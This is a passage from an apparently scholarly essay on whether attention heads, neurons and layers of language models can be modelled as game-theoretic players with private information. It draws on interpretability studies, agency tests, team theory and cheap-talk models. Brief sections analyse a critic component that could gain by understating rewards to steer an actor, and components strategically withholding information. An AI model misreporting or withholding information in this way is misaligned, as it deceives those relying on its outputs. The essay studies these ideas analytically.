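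The result held in other models, but the comparison was less clear in some. In GPT-Neo, random sets removed between 63.5 and 97.1 per cent of the advantage, so the test provides little evidence about that model. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained so many heads that half the heads in the layer-matched control came from it, and that control removed 90.5 per cent. A control drawn only from outside the community removed 2.9 per cent.

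Many heads may also read from the same narrow channel. Wang pooled the scores of all the heads to find the directions they share most, and from these chose two that carry mainly positional information. Deleting these two directions removed 82 to 96 per cent of the copying advantage in six models. It also made prediction of ordinary text worse, and much worse in the Pythia models, so the directions serve other purposes. They resemble a low-capacity public signal more than a private one.

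Wang stresses that the map shows only potential connections. The weights show that a reader would respond if a writer wrote along a certain direction, but not whether this happens on any given prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) addresses that gap for attention by tracing which signals from earlier components caused a head to attend from one token to another.

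### How far the slices overlap

If heads in the same layer read different directions, they might have different information even though they receive the same vector. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared the heads in one layer of a 67-million-parameter language model, giving more weight to directions along which the model's data varied most. The subspaces that the heads read through $W_V$ overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly less, and the subspaces they wrote to overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly more.

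Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak. Even so, an overlap near chance means the heads read largely different directions. For comparison, a random 64-dimensional subspace in GPT-2 small captures on average one twelfth of the squared length of any given vector. The heads in their study also worked together on tasks such as attending to the previous token. The researchers suggest that splitting the directions among several heads lets the layer carry forward more information than one head could.

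Some pairs of heads write to much more similar subspaces than others do. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined five heads that write positional information into a 768-dimensional stream, each using about two dimensions. On a scale where 1 means the same subspace, one pair overlapped by 0.61 and another by 0.02. Both were above the chance level of 0.004.

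Attention and MLP blocks can match much more closely. In a small network with a 128-dimensional stream, *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.92 between the main directions that attention wrote to and those that the MLP read. The average between the MLP's own reading and writing directions was 0.33, close to what random subspaces of that size would give. The MLP in this network therefore had good access to attention's output but wrote its own results in largely different directions.

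None of these overlaps shows whether the components' information partitions differ. In the two-number stream that encodes a card's colour and rank, the neuron with reading direction (2, 1) gives a different value for each of the four cards. A neuron with direction (1, −2) does too, giving −1, 3, −3 and 1, so the two neurons have the same partition even though their directions are at right angles and they read entirely different slices. The neurons that read only colour and only rank are also at right angles, but their partitions differ. Differences in geometry make private information possible, but to establish it, one would have to compare how the readings change from prompt to prompt.

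### Facts in the weights

A model's weights also contain facts that the prompt doesn't. When a model completes "The spouse of John Lennon is" with "Yoko Ono", the name comes from its weights. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. When the models answered correctly, the output of an MLP block pointed to the predicted word more often than the output of an attention block did. A fact in a layer's weights enters the stream only when the layer's input triggers it, and until then no other component can read it.

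A player's information partition groups the states that the player cannot tell apart. If the state is the prompt, a layer's weights are the same in every state, so a fact stored in them cannot help anyone tell two states apart and is not private information. The fact gives the layer an ability that other parts lack, much as knowing a language does for a translator when everyone can see the same page.

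The answer changes if the state includes the weights. Harsanyi's imaginary lottery could then stand for the random starting weights and the training that followed, and each component's weights would be its type. The other components would get evidence about that type only from what the component writes. This is a coherent way to apply the theory, though it describes uncertainty about which network training produced rather than uncertainty within one known network.

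### Results that arrive too late

The order of the layers creates another asymmetry, since layer 5 can't use what layer 20 computes at the same position. Layer 5 can't use it directly at later positions either, because its attention reads the vectors that entered layer 5 at earlier positions, not the ones that came out of layer 20. In a standard transformer, a late layer's result can reach the early layers only if the model writes it into the text, which then becomes new input.

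This matters when a question takes two steps. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse. Biran and colleagues call Lennon the bridge entity. They removed questions a model could answer by a shortcut, such as producing "Yoko Ono" from the word "Imagine" alone. They then compared correct answers with wrong answers where the model had answered each step correctly on its own.

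To find out when each answer appeared, they copied a vector from the model into a different prompt that asked it to describe an entity, and checked which entity it named. When the model answered correctly, the bridge entity was readable at the end of "Imagine" 46 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, it first appeared at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer appeared at the end of the prompt at layer 13.5. When the model failed, the averages were 11.9 and 17.2. Most of the models resolved the bridge later when they failed, but two of the six resolved it slightly earlier.

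Biran and colleagues suspected that the second step sometimes began in layers that no longer held the necessary fact. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and ran the rest of the model again. This "back-patching" corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the failures. A failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so these figures don't show how often a fixed pair would succeed. Still, they fit the idea that earlier layers could have used the late result if it had reached them.

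Later work supports parts of this account and complicates others. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also found evidence of the bridge entity before the second step began, with the change from the first step to the second at around layer 5 in the model it studied. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that models trained on general text could barely answer a simple two-step question without written reasoning, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

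*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines questions with up to four steps and finds that the steps need not happen in order. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues found no reversal on two-step questions. They propose that early MLP layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers select from them. On this account, a model can fail by recalling too little or selecting badly, as well as by running out of layers.

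Even when timing is the cause, a later layer that has computed "Lennon" has no finer partition than an earlier layer that hasn't, because the vectors at both layers separate almost any two prompts. The earlier layer lacks a result it could use, but its vectors still distinguish the prompts.

An experiment that changes the weights comes closer to a real difference in partitions. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models on new facts, such as a person's change of citizenship. The models could state the new facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but they correctly answered only about 30 per cent of questions that used such a fact as the first of two steps, such as who leads the person's new country. With their original facts, they had correctly answered 51 to 54 per cent of such questions.

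Shi found that the second step begins reading the bridge entity in the middle layers. Inserting a vector for the correct entity helped only if it arrived by then. Fine-tuning had hardly changed what the second step could read. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, where reading ends, the vector's relative distance from the model's usual representation of the new entity was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 after. Yet in 25 to 56 per cent of the wrong answers, models named the new bridge entity itself, so in those cases the new fact had reached the output.

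If the original and fine-tuned models count as two states, the output layers can separate them in such cases, while the components that perform the second step receive nearly the same input in both. These inputs are not identical, so an exact partition would still separate the two states. But the missing information clearly affected behaviour. When Shi replaced only the bridge vector with one for the new entity, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose from between 21 and 28 per cent to about 55 per cent. The second-step components could therefore use the new fact once it was in their input.

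## The case that network parts are not players

Two parts of a network can differ in what they can usefully distinguish, as in Shi's fine-tuning experiment, but this meets only one of the requirements for private information. Private information matters in a game because somebody can exploit it, as a car seller can by hiding a cracked engine. If a head cannot exploit information in this way, a difference between its information partition and another head's only describes how the network is wired.

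### What a player needs

Besides choices and preferences, a player needs beliefs about what it can't observe, such as the probabilities that Harsanyi's players assign to one another's types. Its behaviour must also respond to incentives, so that if an action no longer served its preferences, the player would tend to stop taking it.

There is no obvious way to look for a preference or a belief inside an attention head. It is easier to test whether the head responds to incentives. Such a response would be indirect evidence of preferences and beliefs, since a system that changes its behaviour when the consequences change has something like choices and preferences.

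*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a formal test on this idea. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm is an agent under this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive, whereas a rock blocking a pipe is not, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

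Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse chooses a direction, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the other way. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change chooses left.

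Two further checks show why the mouse adapts. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it should stop responding to the position of the cheese. It should also stop responding to how slippery the ice is if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, which would show that it cared about position only as a means of getting it. The procedure uses experiments like these to identify which variables are decisions, which are objectives, and which decisions belong to the same agent.

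The result can depend on whether the test includes the process that created the system. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer changes.

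### One pass, one text and one training run

Kenton and colleagues work with small diagrams, so applying their test to the parts of a language model is an inference. In a simple example, a neuron writes a number $w$ to the residual stream, and a later component reads that number and multiplies it by $v$. The model outputs $vw$, the correct output is 1, and the loss is $L = (1 - vw)^2$. If $v$ is 1, training brings $w$ to 1.

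Suppose a researcher changes $v$ to −1 during a single forward pass, which is one run of the network over its input. The neuron still writes 1, but the output becomes −1. Like the rock, a component can't adapt to such a change within the pass, because its weights stay the same and nothing computed later in the pass reaches it.

A model has more room to adapt when it generates a long text, because its earlier output becomes part of its later input. If a user explains halfway through a conversation that "yes" will now delete a file, the model may stop answering "yes". The whole model, with the text as its memory, could then pass the test for that change. A head's outputs may also change, although its weights don't. Fixed weights don't disqualify the head as a player, since a player's strategy can be a fixed rule. But the head's outputs might change only because its input did. To show that the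 head itself adapts, a researcher would have to change the effect of its output throughout a text and find that the head compensates. The compensation would also have to disappear when the output had no effect.

Across training, the neuron passes easily. Gradient descent changes $w$ according to the derivative

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = -2v(1 - vw).$$

How training changes $w$ depends on the effect $w$ has. Suppose $w$ starts at 0.5 and $v$ is held constant. If $v$ is 1, the derivative is −1, so training raises $w$ towards 1. If $v$ is −1, the derivative is 3, so training lowers $w$ towards −1. If $v$ is 0, the neuron's output has no effect, so the derivative is 0 and $w$ stays at 0.5.

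However, the neuron passes only in combination with the training process. The derivative depends on $v$, which is not an input to the neuron, so training sets the neuron's behaviour using information that the neuron doesn't have. Calling the neuron a player on this timescale means treating its weights as a strategy that a process with more information has chosen for it.

### One agent or many

Even across training, the test would find a single agent in an ordinary language model, rather than one in each component. It assigns decisions that serve the same objective to the same agent, and all the model's weights are trained to minimize one loss.

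Kenton and colleagues regard this as a limitation. They discuss an assistance game, in which a human and a robot have the same payoff, but the human knows their own preferences and the robot has to infer them from what the human does. The procedure merges the two into one agent despite this difference in information, so its result for a language model can't show whether the components are one agent or a team.

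As a possible fix, they suggest checking whether the best rule for each decision depends on the rule used for the other. Two heads in the same layer would probably count as separate by this test, because what each should write depends on what the other does, and neither receives the other's output.

The answer also depends on how a researcher draws the diagram. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a variable can be a decision in one model of a system and not in another, and that grouping variables together may affect whether the procedure finds an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the stronger criticism that the test relies on a distinction between ordinary variables and "mechanisms", which set how those variables behave, without defining what makes something a mechanism. The same system can therefore contain an agent when drawn with mechanisms but not when drawn without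 them. Weights are natural candidates for mechanisms, but during training they are also just numbers that a program updates. Training clearly differs from a single pass however one draws the diagram, but whether to call training agency is partly a choice.

### Treating a part as if it had goals

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets a different standard for having beliefs and desires, one that doesn't require a system to adapt. In what Dennett calls the intentional stance, an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs. By this standard, a frozen attention head could in principle have beliefs.

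Dennett argues that attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern adds nothing to our predictions. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move, but everyone knew that already. Treating a chess computer this way helps predict its moves, because asking what a sensible player would do narrows dozens of legal moves down to a few.

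Most components seem more like Dennett's lectern than his chess computer, in that attributing beliefs and wants to them doesn't help us predict what they do. For example, a plain description of an induction head's function, which Dennett would call the design stance, predicts that the head will attend to whatever followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. We could also say that the head wants to continue a repeated passage and believes that the current token has appeared before, but this gives the same prediction.

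A researcher could also calculate the head's output exactly from its weights, but Dennett wouldn't accept this as an objection. He imagines Martians who can predict the stock market by tracking particles. He argues that they would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that many different physical movements count as ordering the same shares. The difficulty with treating the head as a player is that the functional description already captures the pattern.

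Dennett's thermostat example suggests another difference between a component and a whole model. The same thermostat could control the water level in a tank if it were connected to other devices, so there is little reason to say that its states are about temperature. The more ways a system has of sensing and acting on its surroundings, the harder it is to repurpose without reorganising it. Oskin repurposed an idle neuron just by changing what it read and wrote. A whole language model is much harder to repurpose, which makes beliefs and goals more useful for describing the model than for describing its neurons.

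This could change if, in new situations, assuming that a component had a goal led to correct predictions that its functional description didn't provide. Dennett also allows more than one pattern to be real in the same system, so finding goals in the whole model wouldn't rule them out in its parts.

### Different information and one objective

If components count as players and all have the training loss as their payoff, they form what economists call a team. *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) quotes Marschak and Radner's 1972 book, which defines a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) adds that the members control different decisions and may base them on different information. He places the theory of teams between the theory of individual decisions and the theory of games.

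The dealer's cards can illustrate this. As before, the four cards are equally likely, and Ann sees only the colour and Ben only the rank. Each must now decide whether to press a button. If both press, each gets £10 if the card is red and high, and loses £6 otherwise. If only one presses, each loses £4. If neither presses, neither gains or loses anything.

When they can't talk, their best plan is for Ann to press on red and Ben to press on high. They gain £10 on red-high, lose £4 on red-low and on black-high, and get nothing on black-low, for an average of £0.50. If Ann can tell Ben the colour, he presses only on red-high, and the average rises to £1.50. If each can tell the other, both press only on red-high, and the average is £2.50. The difference in information costs them money, so they would pay to remove it.

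Ann, however, has no reason to lie and wants Ben to know exactly what she knows. If she reports red when the card is black, Ben presses alone on the high card and both lose £4. If she reports black when it is red, they miss the £10.

The two members can still fail to coordinate. If each expects the other never to press, neither should press, and both get nothing. Neither can improve on this alone, even though a better plan exists, so a search that changed one member's rule at a time would get stuck there.

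Pratt and Zeckhauser, in *Incentive-Based Decentralization*, describe a team as having a centre that works out what information each member will have and tells each one how to act on it. Training is somewhat like this centre because it sets each component's rule to improve the overall score, although it searches in small steps and may not find the best set of rules. The components' partitions limit the rules training can set, because a neuron can't respond differently to two prompts that give it the same reading. Differences in information can therefore affect how well a network works even if it contains no players to exploit them.

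Lying becomes worthwhile if interests differ enough. Suppose only Ann can send a message, and she gets an extra £5 whenever Ben presses. On a black-high card, reporting red now costs her £4 and earns her £5. If Ben realises this, he ignores her report, and his average falls from £1.50 to £0.50, the same as if she couldn't speak. With a £3 bonus, the lie would cost her more than it earned, so she would still be honest.

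Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied this problem in firms made up of partly independent units. A manager whose pay depends on their own unit's results may gain by sending false information to head office. One solution is profit sharing, which pays manager $i$

$$\alpha_i\,\omega_0 + A_i,$$

where $\omega_0$ is the whole firm's payoff, $\alpha_i$ is a positive share and $A_i$ is a constant. The manager then does best when the firm does. The drawback is that everyone pays for one person's mistake, and the scheme doesn't reward good individual work. A shared training loss resembles profit sharing, but training can also calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, which gives it a separate measure for each part.

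### What a conflict of interest adds

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses communication between an informed sender and an uninformed receiver who want somewhat different things. The communication is called cheap talk because messages don't directly affect either side's payoff, aren't binding and can't be checked.

In their best-known example, the state $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The sender sees $\theta$ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a number $a$. The receiver loses $(a - \theta)^2$, so it wants $a$ to equal $\theta$. The sender loses $(a - \theta - b)^2$, so it wants $a$ to equal $\theta + b$, where $b$ is the sender's bias.

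If $b$ is zero, the two form a team and the sender can reveal everything. If $b$ is 0.1 and the receiver believes every message, a sender who sees 0.4 will report 0.5. Precise messages then can't be trusted, but vague ones may be. Suppose the sender says only whether $\theta$ is below or above some cut-off $t$. The receiver chooses the middle of the range, which is $t/2$ for "low" and $(1+t)/2$ for "high". At the cut-off itself, the sender must be indifferent between the two, so the sender's preferred choice, $t + b$, must lie halfway between them:

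$$t + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2} + \frac{1+t}{2}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants the receiver to choose 0.4, which is 0.25 from each. As the bias grows, the "low" range shrinks until it disappears at a bias of one quarter, and from that point the sender can't credibly communicate anything.

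Smaller biases allow more messages. According to *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), at most $N$ distinct messages are possible once the bias reaches $1/(2N(N+1))$, which is 1/4 for one message, 1/12 for two and 1/24 for three. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives a formula for the cut-offs, from which the average losses in the table are calculated for a sender who communicates as much as possible.

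| Bias | Most distinct messages | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Sender's loss under full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.0625 |

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that puts language models in the sender's position, notes that when the receiver learns nothing, the average losses are 1/12 for the receiver and $1/12 + b^2$ for the sender. Under full disclosure, they would be 0 and $b^2$. Both sides would therefore be better off on average if the sender could commit to telling the truth. Without such a commitment, they can't reach full disclosure, because the sender would have a reason to exaggerate to a receiver who believed everything.

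A conflict of interest therefore makes information difficult to share even when the channel is free and unlimited. Team members who share the same interests but have different information need only a good enough channel and a suitable plan. When interests conflict, the receiver also has to consider why the sender chose the message, and the sender has to consider how the receiver will interpret it.

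A team with a narrow channel would also send vague messages, so vagueness alone isn't evidence of conflict. Limited space, interference and the needs of the task are simpler explanations than deliberate vagueness for the narrow signals that Merullo and colleagues found between heads. One way to tell the difference would be to widen the channel and continue training. A team should send more if the extra information is useful, whereas a biased sender would stay vague because the conflict would remain.

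### Whether a shared loss means a shared end

A defender of components as players can reply that a shared training loss doesn't guarantee that the learned parts pursue the same end. Training adjusts weights to do well on average over the training data, so a part may learn to do something that usually helps and keep doing it in situations where it hurts. Two parts might then push the output in opposite directions.

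Opposition of this kind is weak evidence of conflict. The accelerator and brake in a car have opposite effects, but both serve the driver. A head that lowers the probability of a repeated name can improve the overall prediction by correcting another head that raises it too much. A part that behaves the same way outside the conditions where it helped may be following a fixed rule, as the thermostat does when it keeps switching on a heater that now cools the room.

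*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) models a network as a combination of subagents, each with its own utility. The utility is based on the logarithm of a probability, to match the way language models learn to predict text. The paper identifies when combining the subagents can benefit all of them and when it must make some worse off. One network can therefore be described consistently as a compromise between competing interests. But these interests are assumptions of the model, so the paper doesn't establish that any particular head has one.

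The case for conflict is stronger when designers give parts different objectives. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, the actor chooses an action and the critic estimates the reward for each possible action. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as seeking the action with the highest estimate, and the critic as trying to make its estimate for the chosen action match the actual reward. The actor and critic count as two agents under their test, though the researchers add that a less detailed diagram with a single agent is also accurate.

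Their description allows a conflict they don't discuss. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, and another always gives 4. If the critic estimates the average rewards accurately, as 5 and 4, the actor picks the risky action and the critic's average squared error is 25. If the critic instead estimates 3 and 4, the actor picks the safe action and the error is zero. The critic improves its score by understating the risky action's average reward, but the average reward the actor receives falls from 5 to 4. A fully strategic critic would do this. An ordinary trained critic might not, because its updates usually ignore its influence on the actor's choice.

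Most language models have no such division during their main training, though one whose experts belonged to separate owners might. Different inputs or a drop in performance would not be enough to show that parts of an ordinary model have conflicting goals. Researchers could test for such goals by changing what a single component's output does and then retraining that component. If it kept producing the same result, even though this lowered the overall score and training could easily have found a better setting, that would suggest it has a goal of its own.

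Evidence of strategic withholding would be harder to get. Researchers would have to show that a component could distinguish two situations, that another part could have used the distinction, and that the stream had room to carry it. They would also have to show that the component began sending the information when doing so served its supposed goal, and stopped when it didn't. Otherwise, the component might not be sending the information simply because doing so was never useful during training.

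## Models that treat neurons, layers or brain systems as players

Researchers can model the parts of a network or a brain as players in a game even without evidence that those parts have goals of their own. In most such models of artificial networks, the players either have the same interests or have no information worth hiding. Private information matters much more in economic models of the brain, which combine it with conflicting interests.

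### Training as a game

Schuurmans and Zinkevich, in *Deep Learning Games* (2016), describe training as a game in which some players choose weights and others choose straight lines. For example, a network might have a single weight $w$, an input of 1 and a correct output of 1, with a loss of $(1-w)^2$. Without seeing each other's choices, a protagonist chooses $w$ and an antagonist chooses a straight line that never rises above the loss curve. The antagonist's payoff is the height of this line at the network's output $z$, and the protagonist's payoff is minus that height.

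If $w$ is 0.5, the loss is 0.25, and the antagonist's best line is $0.75 - z$, which touches the curve at that point. The protagonist would then gain by raising $w$. If $w$ is 1, the antagonist's best line is flat at zero, and neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it is also the lowest point of the loss. Schuurmans and Zinkevich prove that Nash equilibria and lowest points always coincide in a one-layer network with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss.

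A deeper network has one protagonist for each unit outside the input layer, and that protagonist chooses the weights on the unit's incoming connections. All the protagonists have the same payoff. Each unit also has a "zanni", which chooses a straight line that never rises above the unit's activation function. The height of the line at the unit's input becomes both the unit's output and the zanni's payoff. For example, if a unit squares its input $z$ and receives 3, the zanni's best line is $6z - 9$, which gives 9, the unit's normal output. The line that touches the curve at 2 would give only 8. A zanni's interests differ from the protagonists' because it always gains from a higher output, even when a lower one would reduce the loss.

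When the antagonist and zannis all choose their best lines, the protagonists' shared payoff equals minus the loss, and both change in the same way with each weight. Backpropagation, the usual way of calculating how each weight affects the loss, amounts to computing these best lines.

By the main theorem, a set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if and only if the lines are the best ones and the weights satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. If the weights can take any value, a KKT point is one where the loss has zero slope in every direction. If the weights must stay within some set, a KKT point can also be a point on the set's boundary where the loss slopes downwards only in directions that leave the set.

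A network can be at an equilibrium and still perform poorly. If a network has two weights, $v$ and $w$, and a loss of $(1-vw)^2$, setting both to zero is an equilibrium, because changing either one alone leaves the output at zero. The loss there is 1, but it would be zero if both weights were 1. Ann and Ben fail to coordinate in the same way when each expects the other not to press the button.

The players also have different information. The antagonist and zannis choose a separate line for each training example, while each protagonist chooses one set of weights for all of them. Schuurmans and Zinkevich point out that this is equivalent to a game in which nature picks an example and shows it only to the antagonist and zannis, and then everyone moves at once. The antagonist and zannis can distinguish training examples that the protagonists cannot, and the protagonists' payoff depends on which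 example nature picked. Formally, this meets all the requirements for private information.

The only function of this private information in the model is to make the protagonists choose the same weights for every example, as a single network must. No player conceals anything or tries to infer what another knows, because they all move simultaneously and send no messages. The zannis' information is also very different from a neuron's. To explain how a zanni finds its best line, Schuurmans and Zinkevich imagine it holding a copy of every protagonist's algorithm, whereas a neuron responds to one direction of one vector.

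The game did lead to a way of training networks with regret matching, in which a player tracks how much better each option would have done than its actual choices and favours the options with the largest differences. On images of handwritten digits, networks trained this way made fewer test errors than those trained with standard methods. In one network, the method also set between 26 and 63 per cent of the weights in each layer to zero. The game may explain only part of these results, because the researchers also limited the total size of the weights entering each unit, which encourages zeros, and did not apply this limit to the standard methods.

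### Units that share the network's loss

*Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (Balduzzi, 2016) has a simpler set of players, the network's units. Each unit chooses its incoming weights, and every unit's loss is the network's loss.

Suppose the correct output is 10, the rest of the network contributes 4, and the later weights double one unit's output. If that unit outputs $a$, the squared error is $(10 - 4 - 2a)^2 = 4(a-3)^2$, so its best output is 3. The best output for one unit therefore depends on what the others do, even though they all share the same loss.

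Units receive different information because of the ReLU activation function. A unit with a negative input is inactive, so it adds nothing to the output, receives no error signal and doesn't change its weights. Balduzzi describes the training history as a signal that guides the players, and notes that inactive players do not observe it. Two units with the same loss can therefore learn from different sets of examples.

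This affects how fast they learn. A player's regret is the gap between its average loss and the loss it would have had with the best fixed choice. Balduzzi's upper bound on a unit's regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds in which the unit is active. After 10,000 rounds, other things being equal, the bound is ten times as high for a unit active in 100 of them as for one active in all of them.

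Balduzzi shows that these networks are potential games, in which a single function determines every player's incentives. Here that function is the network's loss, so the units form a team and none could gain by withholding its examples.

Both 2016 papers treat units that share weights as one player. Schuurmans and Zinkevich explain that it is hard to make one player's options depend on another's choice when players move simultaneously. Neither paper covers attention, but the same reasoning suggests that a head is one player across the whole text, because it uses the same weights at every position.

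### Units that learn from a common reward

In Balduzzi's game, backpropagation gives each unit a signal of how its output affected the loss. In *Asynchronous Coagent Networks*, Kostas, Nota and Thomas (2020) study units that can learn without that signal. Each unit, called a coagent, is a small reinforcement learning algorithm. It receives certain inputs, samples an output with probabilities that depend on its weights, and gets the same reward as every other coagent. For each coagent, the rest of the network is part of the environment.

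Each coagent $i$ adjusts its weights $\theta_i$ in the direction

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t G_t\, \frac{\partial \ln \pi_i(X_t, U_t, \theta_i)}{\partial \theta_i}\right].$$

Here $X_t$ is what the coagent receives at time $t$, $U_t$ is its output, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that it chooses that output. $G_t$ is the total reward from time $t$ on, with later rewards discounted by the factor $\gamma$. The formula makes outputs more likely when high rewards follow them, and it uses nothing about the other coagents except their effect on the reward.

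This works because the probability of a whole chain of outputs is the product of the coagents' separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

$$\frac{\partial \ln \Pi}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \ln \pi_i}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\Pi$ is the probability of the chain and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. If each coagent has its own weights, they appear in only one term of the sum. Its local calculation then gives exactly its part of the policy gradient, the direction that most quickly raises the whole network's expected reward. Shokrian Zini, Pedramfar and colleagues (2020), in *Coagent Networks Revisited*, prove a version for coagents that share weights, in which the policy gradient is a sum of the coagents' contributions.

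Ann and Ben could learn their button game this way. Suppose Ben already presses on high cards. When Ann sees red, pressing earns her £3 on average and not pressing loses £2. When she sees black, pressing loses £5 and not pressing loses £2. By trying both and tracking the results, she can learn to press only on red, without knowing the card's rank or even that Ben exists. She can still settle on a worse rule if Ben never presses, and Kostas and colleagues prove only that such networks reach locally optimal rules.

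Coagents can therefore have different information partitions, which limit what each can do. But they share a reward, so none has a reason to mislead another. The proof also depends on this shared reward. Shokrian Zini and colleagues note that their result does not apply when coagents have separate sources of reward, because the calculation then has to combine different quantities.

Using so little information makes learning noisy. A coagent receives no information about whether its own output or another coagent's produced a good reward, and the problem grows with the number of coagents. Kostas, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Coagent Networks*, tested 40 coagents on teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Their average score was 4,187, compared with 5,742 for a strong method that uses backpropagation and about 2,600 for a reasonable walk. The stronger method also reused its data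 and had other refinements, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of noise alone.

In this network, 32 coagents each sent one binary signal to a second group of eight, which controlled the robot. The numbers of weights suggest that the first group received the robot's whole state and the second only the 32 signals. If so, the first group could distinguish states that the second could not. Because the signals were partly random, the second group also received the outcomes of random choices that individual members of the first did not. An ordinary transformer makes no such random choices within a forward pass.

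### Giving each part its own objective

Djehiche and Tembine (2024), in *The outcomes of generative AI are exactly the Nash equilibria*, treat each layer as a player. The weights are fixed, and layer $l$ chooses its output $z$ to minimise

$$f_l(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - (W_l x_{l-1} + b_l)\rVert^2,$$

where $x_{l-1}$ is the previous layer's output, $W_l$ and $b_l$ are the layer's weights, and $f_l$ is a function derived from its activation function. For ReLU, $f_l$ is zero for non-negative numbers and infinite for negative ones. The layer therefore picks the non-negative number closest to the value it receives, which is 3 if it receives 3 and 0 if it receives −2. ReLU gives the same answers by definition.

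Djehiche and Tembine apply this to networks that feed the last layer's output back into the first. A Nash equilibrium is then a set of outputs that stays the same from one cycle to the next. They prove that with three or more layers, some of these networks are not potential games, so no single function can account for all the layers' objectives.

This is consistent with Balduzzi, whose players choose weights and share the loss, because the players here choose outputs and each has an objective built from its own activation function. Whether a network counts as a potential game therefore depends partly on how the modeller assigns choices and payoffs, and a negative result isn't evidence that trained layers have conflicting goals. The model also contains no hidden state of the world that a layer could have information about.

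*Competition, Stability, and Functionality in Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Circuits* (Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar construction for biological neurons, giving each neuron, or each population of neurons, its own energy to minimise. If every pair of neurons affected each other equally, one energy function would describe the whole network, and its activity would settle at a low point of that function. In real circuits the effects are unequal, because excitatory neurons raise the activity of the neurons they connect to and inhibitory neurons lower it.

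Consider one excitatory population with activity $x_E$ and one inhibitory population with activity $x_I$, both between 0 and 1. Each affects the other with strength 1, and the excitatory population also receives an external input of 0.8. The energies are then

$$E_E = x_E x_I - 0.8x_E + \tfrac{1}{2}x_E^2, \qquad E_I = -x_E x_I + \tfrac{1}{2}x_I^2.$$

The excitatory population does best at $x_E = 0.8 - x_I$ and the inhibitory one at $x_I = x_E$, so both settle at 0.4. The excitatory population's energy is −0.08 there but would be −0.32 if the inhibitory population were silent, so the payoffs in this game conflict.

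The external input resembles a type in Harsanyi's sense because it appears only in the excitatory population's energy. Its being private doesn't affect the result, though, because the inhibitory population's best activity depends only on $x_E$, which reaches that population directly through the connection between the two.

*Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2025) treats MLP neurons as players in three language models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, that the researchers had fine-tuned to score how well documents match a search query. In a hedonic game, players have preferences about which group to join, and a set of groups is stable if no players would all prefer to leave and form a new group together. The researchers gave each neuron a preference for groups containing the three partners with which it had the most "synergy". They say that neurons are not literally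 rational, but that training tends to keep combinations that reduce the loss.

One measure of synergy compares the effect of removing two neurons together with the effects of removing each alone:

$$\phi_{ij} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{-ij} - \ell_{-i} - \ell_{-j} + \ell\right],$$

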